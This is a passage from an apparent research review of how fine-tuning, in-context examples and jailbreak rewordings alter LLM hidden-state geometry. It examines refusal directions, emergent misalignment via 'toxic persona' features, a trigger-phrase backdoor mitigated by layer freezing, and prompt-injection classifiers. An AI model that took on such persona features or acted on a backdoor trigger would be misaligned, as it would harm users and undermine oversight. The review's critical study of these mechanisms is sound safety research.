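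The classifiers may be detecting sexual vocabulary rather than harmfulness. The harmful training prompts described sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones described scenes at home. In Qwen3 4B, the classifiers separated the two sets very well starting at the first layer, where hidden states still mostly reflect individual words. Liu, He and colleagues did match the sentence structure of the two sets, and they don't claim that the models use the signals the classifiers detect when writing an answer.

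They also measured how far each reworded prompt had moved, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of hidden states, averaged over layers:

| Type of rewording in Qwen2.5 7B | Distance from the original harmful prompt | Distance from a matched harmless prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing before the request | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Small added elements | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Change of meaning or role | 0.26 | 0.33 |
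| Framing after the request | 0.47 | 0.67 |

In every case, the reworded prompt stayed closer to the harmful original than to the harmless prompt, and the same was true in Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the idea that attacks often leave most of a prompt's representation unchanged. Liu, He and colleagues go further and say that the most effective rewordings shift towards harmless prompts. Testing that would require the distance between the harmful original and the harmless prompt, which the comparison doesn't include.

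The distances are probably large for framings after the request simply because the hidden states come from the last token, and only these framings change the words just before it. A harmless sentence in the same place might move the hidden state just as far. Random suffixes like those in the refusal experiment would test this.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A shared direction would explain this. If training pushes the hidden states for nearly all prompts along a direction that represents a malicious character, that character should also appear in answers unrelated to the training data. The behaviour is hard to explain if training only teaches the model new answers to a particular kind of question.

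*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a sparse autoencoder feature that was the most effective of those examined at pushing the original model towards misalignment. The pre-training documents that activate it most strongly contain quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it a "toxic persona" feature. Among jailbreak prompts, it activates most on those that try to change the character the model is playing. This is some of the most direct evidence that attacks and fine-tuning can use the same direction, although it concerns only one kind of jailbreak.

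In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models by comparing sparse autoencoder features before and after misalignment training. Training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Amplifying a single feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. Steering misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misaligned answers back to near their original levels.

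Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open pre-training dataset to find out where the features came from. The documents most closely tied to the causal features contained stories about villains, domination and harmful power. This supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned instead of creating one. The idea resembles the view that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper to old abilities, except that this wrapper affects behaviour on almost any subject.

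Researchers can also obtain a direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting a base model's hidden states from those of its fine-tuned version on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used this method, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task. Steering with the resulting pair of directions caused misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas. Misalignment increased with steering strength up to a point, then declined as the model's output degenerated, so a failure at one strength is weak evidence about the direction.

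*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a different contrast. At each layer, it averages the hidden states over the tokens of a misaligned answer, subtracts the same average for an aligned answer, and then averages the differences over 50 prompts. The researchers caution that the result may also reflect the content or style of the answers, which is likely because the two answers are different texts. Comparing two models on the same text avoids this problem, but it captures everything the training changed, including knowledge of the narrow task.

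If steering against a persona feature restores good behaviour, that also has more than one possible explanation. Training may have caused the misalignment by strengthening that feature, but a strong push in the opposite direction could also cancel a change that came about in another way. A stricter test would remove only the amount of the feature that training added and check whether the misalignment disappears.

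### The rest of the change

A direction that controls behaviour may account for very little of the change in the hidden states. Suppose that an attack on Llama 3.1 8B moves a prompt's hidden state by 3 units along the refusal direction and by 0.2 units along each of the 4,095 directions orthogonal to it. The small movements combine to a distance of 12.8 units, so the refusal direction accounts for only about 5% of the squared distance. Reversing the movement along the refusal direction could restore the refusal and still leave about 95% of the squared distance in place.

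Researchers could easily report the share of the movement that lies along the direction, by dividing the squared movement along it by the total squared movement. The refusal studies mostly report behaviour and cosine similarities instead. These measures suit researchers who want to control a model, but they give little support to the claim that nothing else changes.

Conversely, a direction can separate two groups of prompts without controlling how the model responds to them, and directions that do control the response are harder to find. Saglam and colleagues steered a model towards step-by-step reasoning by adding the difference between its representations of prompts with and without such an instruction. But when they moved malicious prompts from the harmful cluster towards the harmless one in preliminary experiments, the model produced gibberish. Arditi and colleagues got much better results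 with a similar contrast, but they tried candidate directions from many layers and token positions and kept the one that worked best.

Even if a change ran entirely along one direction, it could still regroup the map, as it did for the four requests when only the harmful ones moved along r. Removing r from all four would have restored the grouping by subject. The finding that a few directions control refusal is therefore compatible with both a stable map and a reorganised one, and distinguishing them requires checking which prompts are neighbours.

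## At what depth the map changes, under training and under prompting

Mapping the same prompts at every layer helps to distinguish two possible effects of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only adjusts how the last layers use information the model already encodes, prompts should keep the same neighbours until close to the output. If it regroups prompts around the task, new groups should appear wherever the model begins to compute its answer. The maps also show how much ordinary additions to a prompt change them, which gives a baseline for judging attacks, since attacks add text too.

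### Exam questions with and without examples

Doimo and colleagues (2024) directly compared training with prompting in six models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Using 9,181 MMLU questions on 57 subjects, they drew a density-peak map of the last token's hidden states at every layer. They mapped each pre-trained model with the question alone, and again with one, two or five worked examples before the question. They also mapped a version fine-tuned with LoRA, which received the question alone.

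The amount of fine-tuning was chosen to help about as much as five examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly without examples, 65.1% with five examples, and 64.8% after fine-tuning on 1,439 questions. Differences between the five-example map and the fine-tuned map therefore can't be due to one method working better. The fine-tuned model answered 94.8% of its training questions correctly, so it had probably memorised many of them, but the map contains only test questions.

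In all the models, the representations changed abruptly near the middle of the network. In Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 with the question alone, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The number of clusters dropped at the same depth. It was 60 to 70 with examples and under 40 without them in the first half of the network, and mostly between 10 and 20 in the second half. Llama 2 7B, the least accurate model, had no peak in intrinsic dimension, but its clusters changed in the same two phases. On a second set of about 6,700 questions, mostly on science and engineering, the intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B peaked at almost the same depth.

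### Subjects in the early layers

Worked examples mainly affected the first half of the network, where they made the clusters match the subjects much more closely. In Llama 3 8B, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects rose from below 0.27 with the question alone to 0.82 with five examples. At that point, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. The highest values with five examples were 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral. Related subjects, such as medicine and biology or philosophy and law, also lay near each other.

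Fine-tuning had almost no such effect. The table shows the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects in Llama 3 8B, at the layer where each version's clusters best matched the subjects. A higher confidence level (Z) merges more clusters.

| Confidence level | Question alone | Five examples | Fine-tuned, question alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z = 0 | 0.28 (70 clusters) | 0.72 (110 clusters) | 0.35 (69 clusters) |
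| Z = 1.6 | 0.15 (34 clusters) | 0.82 (77 clusters) | 0.23 (34 clusters) |
| Z = 4 | 0.02 (13 clusters) | 0.81 (57 clusters) | 0.05 (17 clusters) |

The fine-tuned model scores slightly higher than the original in every row, but these gaps may be noise. For the five-example maps of Llama 3 70B and Mistral, the values in the main text and the appendix differ by 0.07 and 0.10, which is as large as the gaps here. The difference between the five-example column and the other two is far too large to be this kind of noise, and it holds at every confidence level.

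It is less certain how the examples changed the map. Doimo and colleagues interpret the early clusters as semantic, and say that relevant context lets a model identify the subject sooner. But they took the examples from a set with only five per subject. If the examples came from the question's own subject, as is usual for this test, all the five-example prompts on a subject contain the same five questions, so most of their text is identical, apart perhaps from the order.

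The depth of the effect adds to this suspicion. The match with subjects peaked around layer 3 or 4 of 32, but Acevedo and colleagues found that early layers mainly reflect form and that similarity of meaning is strongest in the central layers. When prompts contained only the question, so that those on the same subject didn't share examples, the match was lower and stayed roughly level until about layer 13.

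Shared text is probably not the whole explanation. With one randomly drawn example, two questions on the same subject would have the same example only a fifth of the time. Identical text alone would then favour up to 285 small clusters, one for each example. Doimo and colleagues report 60 to 70 clusters for prompts with examples, much closer to the number of subjects. Identical text also does not easily explain why related subjects are near each other, since different subjects have different examples, although they may share vocabulary. A control with examples from an unrelated subject would help separate the two effects. If the clusters followed the subject of the examples instead of the subject of the question, the early map would mostly reflect the text that came first.

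### Answers in the late layers

In the second half of the network, fine-tuning had the larger effect. Four or five big clusters formed, each dominated by one answer letter. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, they contained more than 70% of the questions. With five examples, by contrast, a single cluster held about 70% of the questions in the last layers, and the letters were mixed. These are the late-layer ARI values between clusters and answer letters:

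| Model | Fine-tuned | Five examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Highest possible ARI with the correct letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | about 0.25 | under 0.05 | 64.8% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 79.0% | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | about 0.20 | under 0.05 | 59.9% | 0.22 |

The last column, which isn't from the study, is the ARI a fine-tuned model would get if its clusters exactly matched its own answers. It assumes that the four letters are equally common and that the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. This limit matters because the study is inconsistent about which letters it used. The main results refer to the MMLU answers, which suggests the correct letters, but an appendix refers to the letters the model predicted.

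The reported numbers conflict on whether the clusters were compared with the correct letters or the letters the model predicted. In the large clusters of the fine-tuned 8B model, over 90% of the questions shared the same letter. If those were the correct letters, the model's right answers in these clusters alone would make up about 63% of all questions, and it would have to do far worse than chance on the rest to have an accuracy of 64.8%. So the 90% must refer to predicted letters. But clusters that pure would have an ARI of roughly 0.4 with the predicted letters, and the reported value is 0.25, which fits the correct letters better. If the ARI does use the correct letters, all three fine-tuned models grouped questions by their own answers almost as completely as they could, and the gap between the 8B model's 0.25 and the 70B model's 0.45 mostly reflects the 70B model's better accuracy.

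With five examples in the prompt, the two model sizes differ under either interpretation. Llama 3 8B and Mistral formed almost no answer clusters, although they answered about as well as after fine-tuning. In Llama 3 70B, about 80% of the questions formed five large clusters between layers 40 and 77, and in four of these, a single answer letter made up more than 90%. Doimo and colleagues conclude that prompting with examples and fine-tuning converge in larger and more accurate models. Llama 2 70B showed the same tendency to a lesser extent.

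Even when given only the question, Llama 3 70B grouped its prompts by answer, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of about 0.3 in the second half of its layers before it fell to 0.05. The base model therefore already had some of the grouping that one might credit to fine-tuning. Training strengthened this grouping and maintained it until the output. Someone who studied only smaller models could easily have concluded that answer clusters come from changing the weights.

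Doimo and colleagues attribute the clusters to the model's confidence. A model can answer correctly while its hidden states lie just on the right side of a boundary, where the cloud of hidden states has no gap. Separate peaks form when the hidden states move away from the boundary. This fits the earlier objection that a confident classifier has to push its classes apart, and would also explain why a larger model forms answer clusters without training.

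### Neighbours lost before the drop

Doimo and colleagues calculated the neighbourhood overlap between the fine-tuned models and their originals to see whether individual questions kept their neighbours. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral, the overlap fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 of 80. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly alters the layers after the transition, and that the original and fine-tuned maps are similar in the first half of the network.

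That description understates how much the first half changes. An overlap of 0.5 at layer 13 means that the average question had already lost half of its nearest neighbours. The overlap falls more before the drop, from 1 to 0.5, than during it. The early maps are similar in intrinsic dimension, number of clusters and how badly the clusters match the subjects, but all of these can stay the same while questions change neighbours. An ARI between the old and new clusters would have measured the change more directly, but the study reports only their agreement with subjects and letters.

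An overlap of 0.5 may be a smaller change than it sounds. The study doesn't state how many neighbours it compared (k) or give a value for two models that differ only by chance, such as two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. Near ties are common in a cloud like this. In 14 dimensions, a question's 32nd neighbour is only about 5% farther away than its 16th, so small changes in distance can replace much of the list. Two unrelated maps of 9,181 questions would share less than 1% of their neighbours for any k up to 90, so the fine-tuned map still had a lot in common with the original.

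The overlap would tend to fall towards the output even if training altered every layer by the same amount. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a change that enters at layer 5 is usually still present at layer 20. The steep drop around the middle is better evidence than the general decline that training altered some layers more than others, because steady accumulation wouldn't produce it.

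The same reasoning casts doubt on Doimo and colleagues' proposal to give the later layers higher-rank LoRA corrections. They propose this because the hidden states there change the most, but those states may differ mainly because of changes in earlier layers. Finding out which layers cause the difference requires changing the layers themselves.

### Layers that shift sharply before training

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models, each on five datasets ranging from general instructions to school mathematics. They then restored the original weights in a few consecutive layers and measured how much the test loss rose. A large rise means the fine-tuned model depended heavily on the changes in those layers. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations of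 0.61 to 0.87.

They could also predict the ranking without any fine-tuning. For each layer of the original model, they averaged its CKA with the layers just before and after it. A low average marks a change-point layer, where the pattern of similarities among prompts shifts sharply. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the main shift came between layers 8 and 14, and little changed after layer 15. The lower a layer's average CKA, the more the loss tended to rise when they restored its original weights, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97.

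All five models had already had chat or instruction training. For the plain Llama 2 7B, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, so the rule hardly worked for a base model, which is the starting point in most studies of fine-tuning. The contrast between Llama 2 7B and its chat version suggests that earlier training helps create the link, although Liu, Hsiung and colleagues treat change-point layers as an intrinsic property of a model. Both curves are also smooth because each value comes from a group of adjacent layers, which makes strong correlations easier to obtain than with 32 independent layers. Smoothness can't be the full explanation, or the base model would have shown strong correlations too.

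The "most changed" layers here are those whose new weights the fine-tuned behaviour depends on most. The test does not measure how far the hidden states moved or whether prompts swapped neighbours. The CKA shifts followed the top three principal components, the directions along which the prompts vary most, as one would expect from a score that gives extra weight to large values. Removing the largest component at a change-point layer of Llama 2 7B Chat left the meaning of 87% of the answers intact, and the most common change was to introductory phrases and format. A sharp shift in CKA may therefore partly reflect preparation of the answer's style.

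The finding has two uses. When Liu, Hsiung and colleagues trained only the five layers with the sharpest shifts in Llama 2 7B Chat, the test loss fell faster than when they trained the five with the smallest, and came close to the result of training the whole model. They also tried to block a backdoor by freezing layers. They fine-tuned three chat models on 107 harmful instructions, half of them with a trigger phrase and a harmful answer and the rest with safe answers. The table shows the share of answers to a set of harmful requests that GPT-4 gave the worst possible rating:

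| Model | No layers frozen | Five layers with the smallest shifts frozen | Five layers with the largest shifts frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Choosing the right layers clearly helped. But freezing the five least important ones gave about half to three-quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit seems to come from training less of the model. The first experiment also implies that freezing the change-point layers should slow legitimate learning.

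These results fit the overlap curves better than they first appear to, because differences that arise in the middle layers carry through to later ones. Late hidden states can therefore differ most from the original even when the weights that matter most are near the middle. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different versions of the models. Still, it suggests that the cause of a late regrouping may lie several layers before the regrouping appears on the map.

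### Concepts that ordinary context rearranges

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used prompts that, unlike worked examples, ask a model to change what its words mean. They placed common, unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid or a ring and linked adjacent words. For the grid, they walked at random from word to word along the links and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence with no explanation. To predict the next word, the model has to work out which words are linked. As the sequence grew, the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens and examined how the averages were arranged.

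With enough context, the model's representations of the words formed the shape of the grid or ring. In a ring that put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, their representations were still fairly close at layer 6, in keeping with the words' ordinary meanings, but were almost opposite each other by layer 26. This counts as regrouping, and it happened without training or an attack.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between linked words:

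E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i, and the sum runs over all linked pairs. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. A fall in energy doesn't by itself show regrouping, because a movement that halved every distance would cut the energy to a quarter while leaving the words' relative positions unchanged. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation after standardising the hidden states and got similar but noisier results. Together with the plots, these results are good evidence that the words' relative positions changed.

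Part of the effect could arise simply because attention mixes earlier tokens into a word's hidden state. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a linked neighbour, so averaging many of a word's hidden states would add a little of each neighbour and draw linked words together. It's harder to see why mixing would produce a sudden change once the context passes a certain length. Park and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that changing the hidden states along the directions of the new arrangement affects the model's predictions.

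The arrangement from pre-training persisted more when the words already had a strong order. When the days of the week were placed on a ring in scrambled order, the two directions of greatest variation at layer 21 still held the calendar order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Many days may therefore have stayed closest to their calendar neighbours, although the model learned to follow the new order in its predictions. In *ICLR*, context overrode one arrangement but only added to another, depending on how firmly pre-training had fixed it.

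*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeats the experiment and confirms that words increasingly take on the layout of the graph as the context grows. In some combinations of model and graph, the layout appeared early and then degraded. The paper also finds that models often can't use the new representations flexibly, so even when the map has clearly regrouped, the model may not be able to apply what it seems to have learned.

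In more ordinary sentences, the change is subtler. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral phrase ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They subtracted each word's hidden state in the neutral phrase from its hidden state in the others. Across 23 pre-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, words moved by different amounts and in different directions. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones, and words with many others close to them in meaning moved less. The correlations were modest, around 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude.

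Hu and colleagues stress that no single direction dominates, since the largest principal component explains only 7% to 15% of the variance. But that calculation normally subtracts the average movement first, so it leaves out any movement the words share. Their other measure includes shared movement, and the spread they report corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees between a word's movement and the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. At those angles, roughly 40% to 60% of the squared movement lies along the shared direction. Changing the phrase therefore seems to produce a shift common to all words, plus a sizeable shift that differs from word to word.

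Only the second part can regroup the words, and it's unclear how often it does. Hu and colleagues compare the pattern of similarities across models and find that it's largely shared, but they don't compare the neutral phrase with the others within one model, though they have the hidden states to do so. Their evidence that relations between concepts remain consistent is mostly about consistency from one model to another. When they mixed up which words appeared in which phrases, the models' representations agreed less, and this drop in agreement was larger in later layers.

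This seems to conflict with the result for the exam questions, where examples reorganised the early layers most. A likely reason is that the examples and the questions shared a subject. A prompt full of chemistry shares vocabulary with other chemistry prompts, so the early layers can group them without working out anything new. On the scrambled ring, the words' usual meanings didn't help, and the model had to infer the links from the sequence, which takes more layers. The exam experiment also mapped the end of the prompt, while the ring experiment mapped the words themselves.

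### What depth settles, and what a difference at layer 1 means

On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning seems to change the map well before the last few layers. The steep loss of neighbours began about 40% of the way through both Llama 3 models, whereas in BERT most of the change was in the top layers. Fine-tuning seems to keep the coarse features of the first half while replacing many individual neighbours. There is good evidence that it regroups prompts around the task in the second half. But these questions have four fixed answers, so the objection from classification still applies, and Llama 3 70B formed similar groups from context alone.

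Depth is less helpful for the other two views. A shift along a few directions could start at any layer, and it may or may not regroup the prompts. For attacks, the experiments on ordinary context mainly provide a baseline. Harmless text can rearrange a model's representations in both early and late layers, so a changed map under attack is a sign of an unusual mode only if it differs from what equally long and varied harmless text would produce.

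The standard is especially hard to meet at layer 1, where Fay and colleagues could already tell injected prompts from clean ones. All their prompts end the same way, so the last token starts from the same vector in each, and any difference after layer 1 must come from what attention adds. In this layer, an attention head takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. Each token's contribution depends only on the token itself, and its weight depends on both the token and its distance from the end. The feedforward step then transforms the result.

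After layer 1, the last token's hidden state can reflect which words a prompt contains, roughly where they are and how long the prompt is, but not that some of the words form an instruction, because the model has not yet had a chance to combine them. Verbs such as "write" and "list" may be more common in injected tasks, which could be enough for a classifier. Shuffling the injected words would destroy the instruction but barely change this hidden state. At layer 16, where the model has had time to combine the words, comparing shuffled with unshuffled injections would be a much better test of whether the instruction itself changes the map.

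## Whether a changed map explains changed behaviour

Llama 3 8B answered exam questions about equally well when given five worked examples and when fine-tuned, although its maps looked very different in the two cases. A difference between maps may therefore have little to do with performance. Behaviour can also differ when the maps look similar, because it depends on both the hidden states and what later layers do with them.

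The four requests about bank accounts and rose bushes illustrate both cases. Suppose the next layer multiplies the harm coordinate by a weight w, and the model refuses if the result is above 0.5. At the start, harmful requests have a harm coordinate of 1 and harmless ones 0, so with w = 1 the model refuses the two harmful requests. After the regrouping, the harmful requests have a coordinate of 6. If training also lowers w to 1/6, the model still refuses the same two requests, even though each request has a new nearest neighbour. If training instead leaves the map unchanged and sets w to 0, the model answers all four requests.

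### Different hidden states with the same output

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input and W₁x is the hidden state. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input. If Q is a rotation, the hidden states only move. If it stretches some directions more than others, as in the example above, they can regroup. In one demonstration, the researchers chose weights that arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output on its training data.

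They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit it predicted for any training image.

Braun and colleagues took random walks through sets of linear networks that all compute the same function. A linear classifier, or probe, trained on the hidden states at the start of a walk soon became inaccurate. So if a probe works on a base model but fails on the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model may still have the information in a form the probe can't read.

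RSA reliably tracked function only when the networks met an extra condition, such as losing the least accuracy when their weights change slightly at random. All networks that meet this condition have the same pattern of similarities among inputs. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data didn't impose a common pattern. These results concern which networks can exist, and a fine-tuned language model is unlikely to end up with an arbitrary arrangement because it starts from its base model's weights. But the results show that one can't assume a link between map and behaviour without testing it.

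In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models behave differently, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference comes from the final classification layer. They add that models that behave alike can still have very different hidden states. The exception doesn't apply to attacks, because the weights are fixed. An attack that changes the next-token probabilities must therefore change the last token's final hidden state, but not necessarily that state's neighbours.

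*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to conclude instead that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Its definition of representational similarity is much stricter than a high CKA, since it treats it as the special case in which the task is to reconstruct the whole input. The guarantee also seems to concern what one could extract from the hidden states. Setting w to 0 leaves that unchanged and changes only what the model's own later layers extract, which its behaviour depends on.

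### Layers that change and layers that matter

If a changed map explains changed behaviour, we might expect the layers that change most to matter most for the task. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), using GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B. They fully fine-tuned each model on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French.

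CKA similarity between the base and fine-tuned models was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where it apparently fell to about 0.7 to 0.9. The researchers also applied the model's output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see how soon the correct answer became readable. Fine-tuning made the answer more readable mostly in later layers. Changes in attention were less regular and depended on the model and task.

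To find out which parts of the model matter, they used edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge is a route by which one component's output, such as that of an attention head, enters a later component's input. The exact way to test an edge is activation patching, in which researchers replace what passes along it with what would have passed for a corrupted input, then measure the effect on the output. This takes a separate run for every edge, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if one counts the three inputs of each attention head separately. EAP instead estimates the effects of all the edges at once:

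S = | average of ∇L · (a − a′) |

Here a and a′ are the values the receiving component gets under the normal and corrupted inputs, L is the correct token's score minus its best competitor's, and ∇L is the rate at which L changes with a. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from a to a′. Suppose L equals a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 above that. If a is 3 and a′ is 0, the slope at a is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero, although patching it would lower L by 1.

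For sentiment, Li and colleagues corrupted the inputs by masking the words that most clearly revealed the opinion. They masked the answer in the passage for question answering and the entire English sentence for translation. They then set all but the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task to zero, and the models kept at least 90% of their original performance.

As a check on the estimates, they patched the top 400 edges directly. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The top edges matter more, but the damage from the random ones is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. In GPT-2 Small, 400 random edges would include only about five of the top 400. If the model keeps 90% of its performance without any of the other edges, corrupting a few hundred of them shouldn't cut performance in half. The discrepancy may arise because the corrupted input sends misleading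 information along these edges, while setting them to zero sends none. Either way, the rest of the model matters more than the 90% figure suggests.

EAP importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention. Li and colleagues measured this with a normalised entropy, which is 1 if all layers have equal shares and 0 if one layer has everything. For EAP it was between 0.40 and 0.74. An even split among four layers of a 12-layer model would give 0.56, so importance was concentrated, but not extremely so. The layers with the highest EAP importance were often not those whose attention had changed most. The researchers describe the two as only weakly correlated but don't give a coefficient, so it's hard to know how weak the relationship is.

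The mismatch is good evidence against judging a layer's importance in a fine-tuned model by how much it changed, but weaker evidence that the changes don't matter. Because changes accumulate across layers, a low CKA near the output may come from corrections in earlier layers. EAP also measured what the fine-tuned model needs for the task, which isn't necessarily what made it better than the base model. A component that already worked before fine-tuning can be essential without having changed. Restoring the original weights of a few layers, as Liu, Hsiung and colleagues did, tests the contribution of training more directly.

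### Shared edges and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at another. Li and colleagues asked whether this happens because both tasks depend on the same edges. They compared 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks in each model and reported that performance on the other task fell more when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges.

The results they list for individual pairs support this in only two of the four models. The correlation between overlap and loss, calculated from those results, is about 0.55 in Qwen2 and 0.26 in Llama 3.2 1B, but about −0.06 in GPT-2 Small, for which they report 0.5, and −0.28 in Llama 2 7B. For example, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a question-answering dataset lowered its performance on one translation dataset by 88%, although the two datasets shared only 3.5% of their top edges. Fine-tuning it on restaurant and business reviews lowered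 its performance on the same question-answering dataset by 0.6%, although those two shared 44.5% of their top edges.

An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. In nine combinations of model and tasks, the researchers froze the components that both tasks used and fine-tuned only the rest on the first task. Performance on the second task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. However, they used only the 0.5-billion and 1-billion-parameter models, and didn't compare this with freezing an equal number of components that the tasks don't share. That comparison matters because freezing any part of a model limits how much it can change. In the backdoor experiment of Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, even freezing unimportant layers helped.

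The largest gain, 84%, also looks too big to be a simple recovery. It came from Qwen2, with question answering as the first task and translation as the second. In the individual results, translation performance had fallen by 31% to 42% for such task pairs, and an 84% gain would more than reverse that. Either the measurements differ between the two experiments, or freezing these components did more than protect the model's existing abilities.

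### Communities of modules

Network maps allow a more specific prediction than a comparison of layers does. If a community of parts works together on a kind of task, training that community should help with the task more than training other parts. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) tested this on three versions of Llama 2, including one tuned for chat.

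Their nodes were modules, meaning individual weight matrices. Each layer has seven, four for attention and three for the feedforward step. To link them, Bhandari and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They asked GPT-3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required.
2. For each dataset, they pruned the model, removing the weights that seemed to matter least for its questions. A module counted as important if many of its weights survived and pruning had changed the model's accuracy little.
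3. They linked modules that were important for the same skills, and ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times to find groups that recurred.

The communities of modules differed significantly in their mix of skills. When the researchers grouped the skills by the modules they relied on, the groups didn't match the usual categories of cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree, was between about −0.05 and 0.08, no better than chance.

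For the main test, Bhandari and colleagues matched each community of modules with datasets that needed its skills. They then fine-tuned either that community, the same number of modules chosen at random, or all the modules. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy in every model. Choosing modules by community gave no significant advantage over choosing them at random, even though the community's weights changed the most. A large change in the modules that a map picks out therefore didn't produce a similarly large improvement in accuracy.

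This was a fair test of whether the map helps in choosing what to train, and it did not help. The test doesn't settle whether the communities exist. The random modules were of the same types as those they replaced and only one or two layers away, so they may have served similar functions. The researchers also mention a validation set of 100 questions. If they measured accuracy on it, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which could hide a modest advantage. The result also fits Kowsher and colleagues' argument that training almost any slice of a pre-trained model is enough to learn a new task. If they are right, fine-tuning is a poor way to find out which parts the model normally uses.

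### Networks of neurons that are active together

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used graph probing to estimate how well a model predicts text. For each of about 10,000 texts, they calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons (the individual numbers in a hidden state) over the text's 256 to 1,024 tokens. These correlations formed a separate network for each text, and the researchers trained a simple probe to estimate the model's perplexity from that network. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token, so a lower value means better prediction.

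In three small models, the networks explained 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity between new texts, while probes on the neurons' activity explained 39% to 43%. With only the strongest 1% of links kept, the networks still explained over 60%. Results were similarly strong in larger models of up to 14 billion parameters.

That is a strong predictive result, but the comparison favours the networks because their probe receives far more numbers as input. GPT-2 Small has 768 neurons per layer by this definition, which gives 294,528 distinct correlations. Perplexity also varies between texts partly because some are harder to predict than others. Repetitive text, for instance, is usually easy to predict and could well produce its own pattern of correlations. A probe that recognises such patterns would predict perplexity well even if the correlations had no effect on the model's predictions.

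Zheng and colleagues therefore also intervened. In a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they set 1% of the neurons to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU:

| Neurons set to zero | Fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random | Under 1% |
| Most active | At least 20% |
| Hubs, with the strongest connections | 45% in the smallest model, rising to 70% in the largest |

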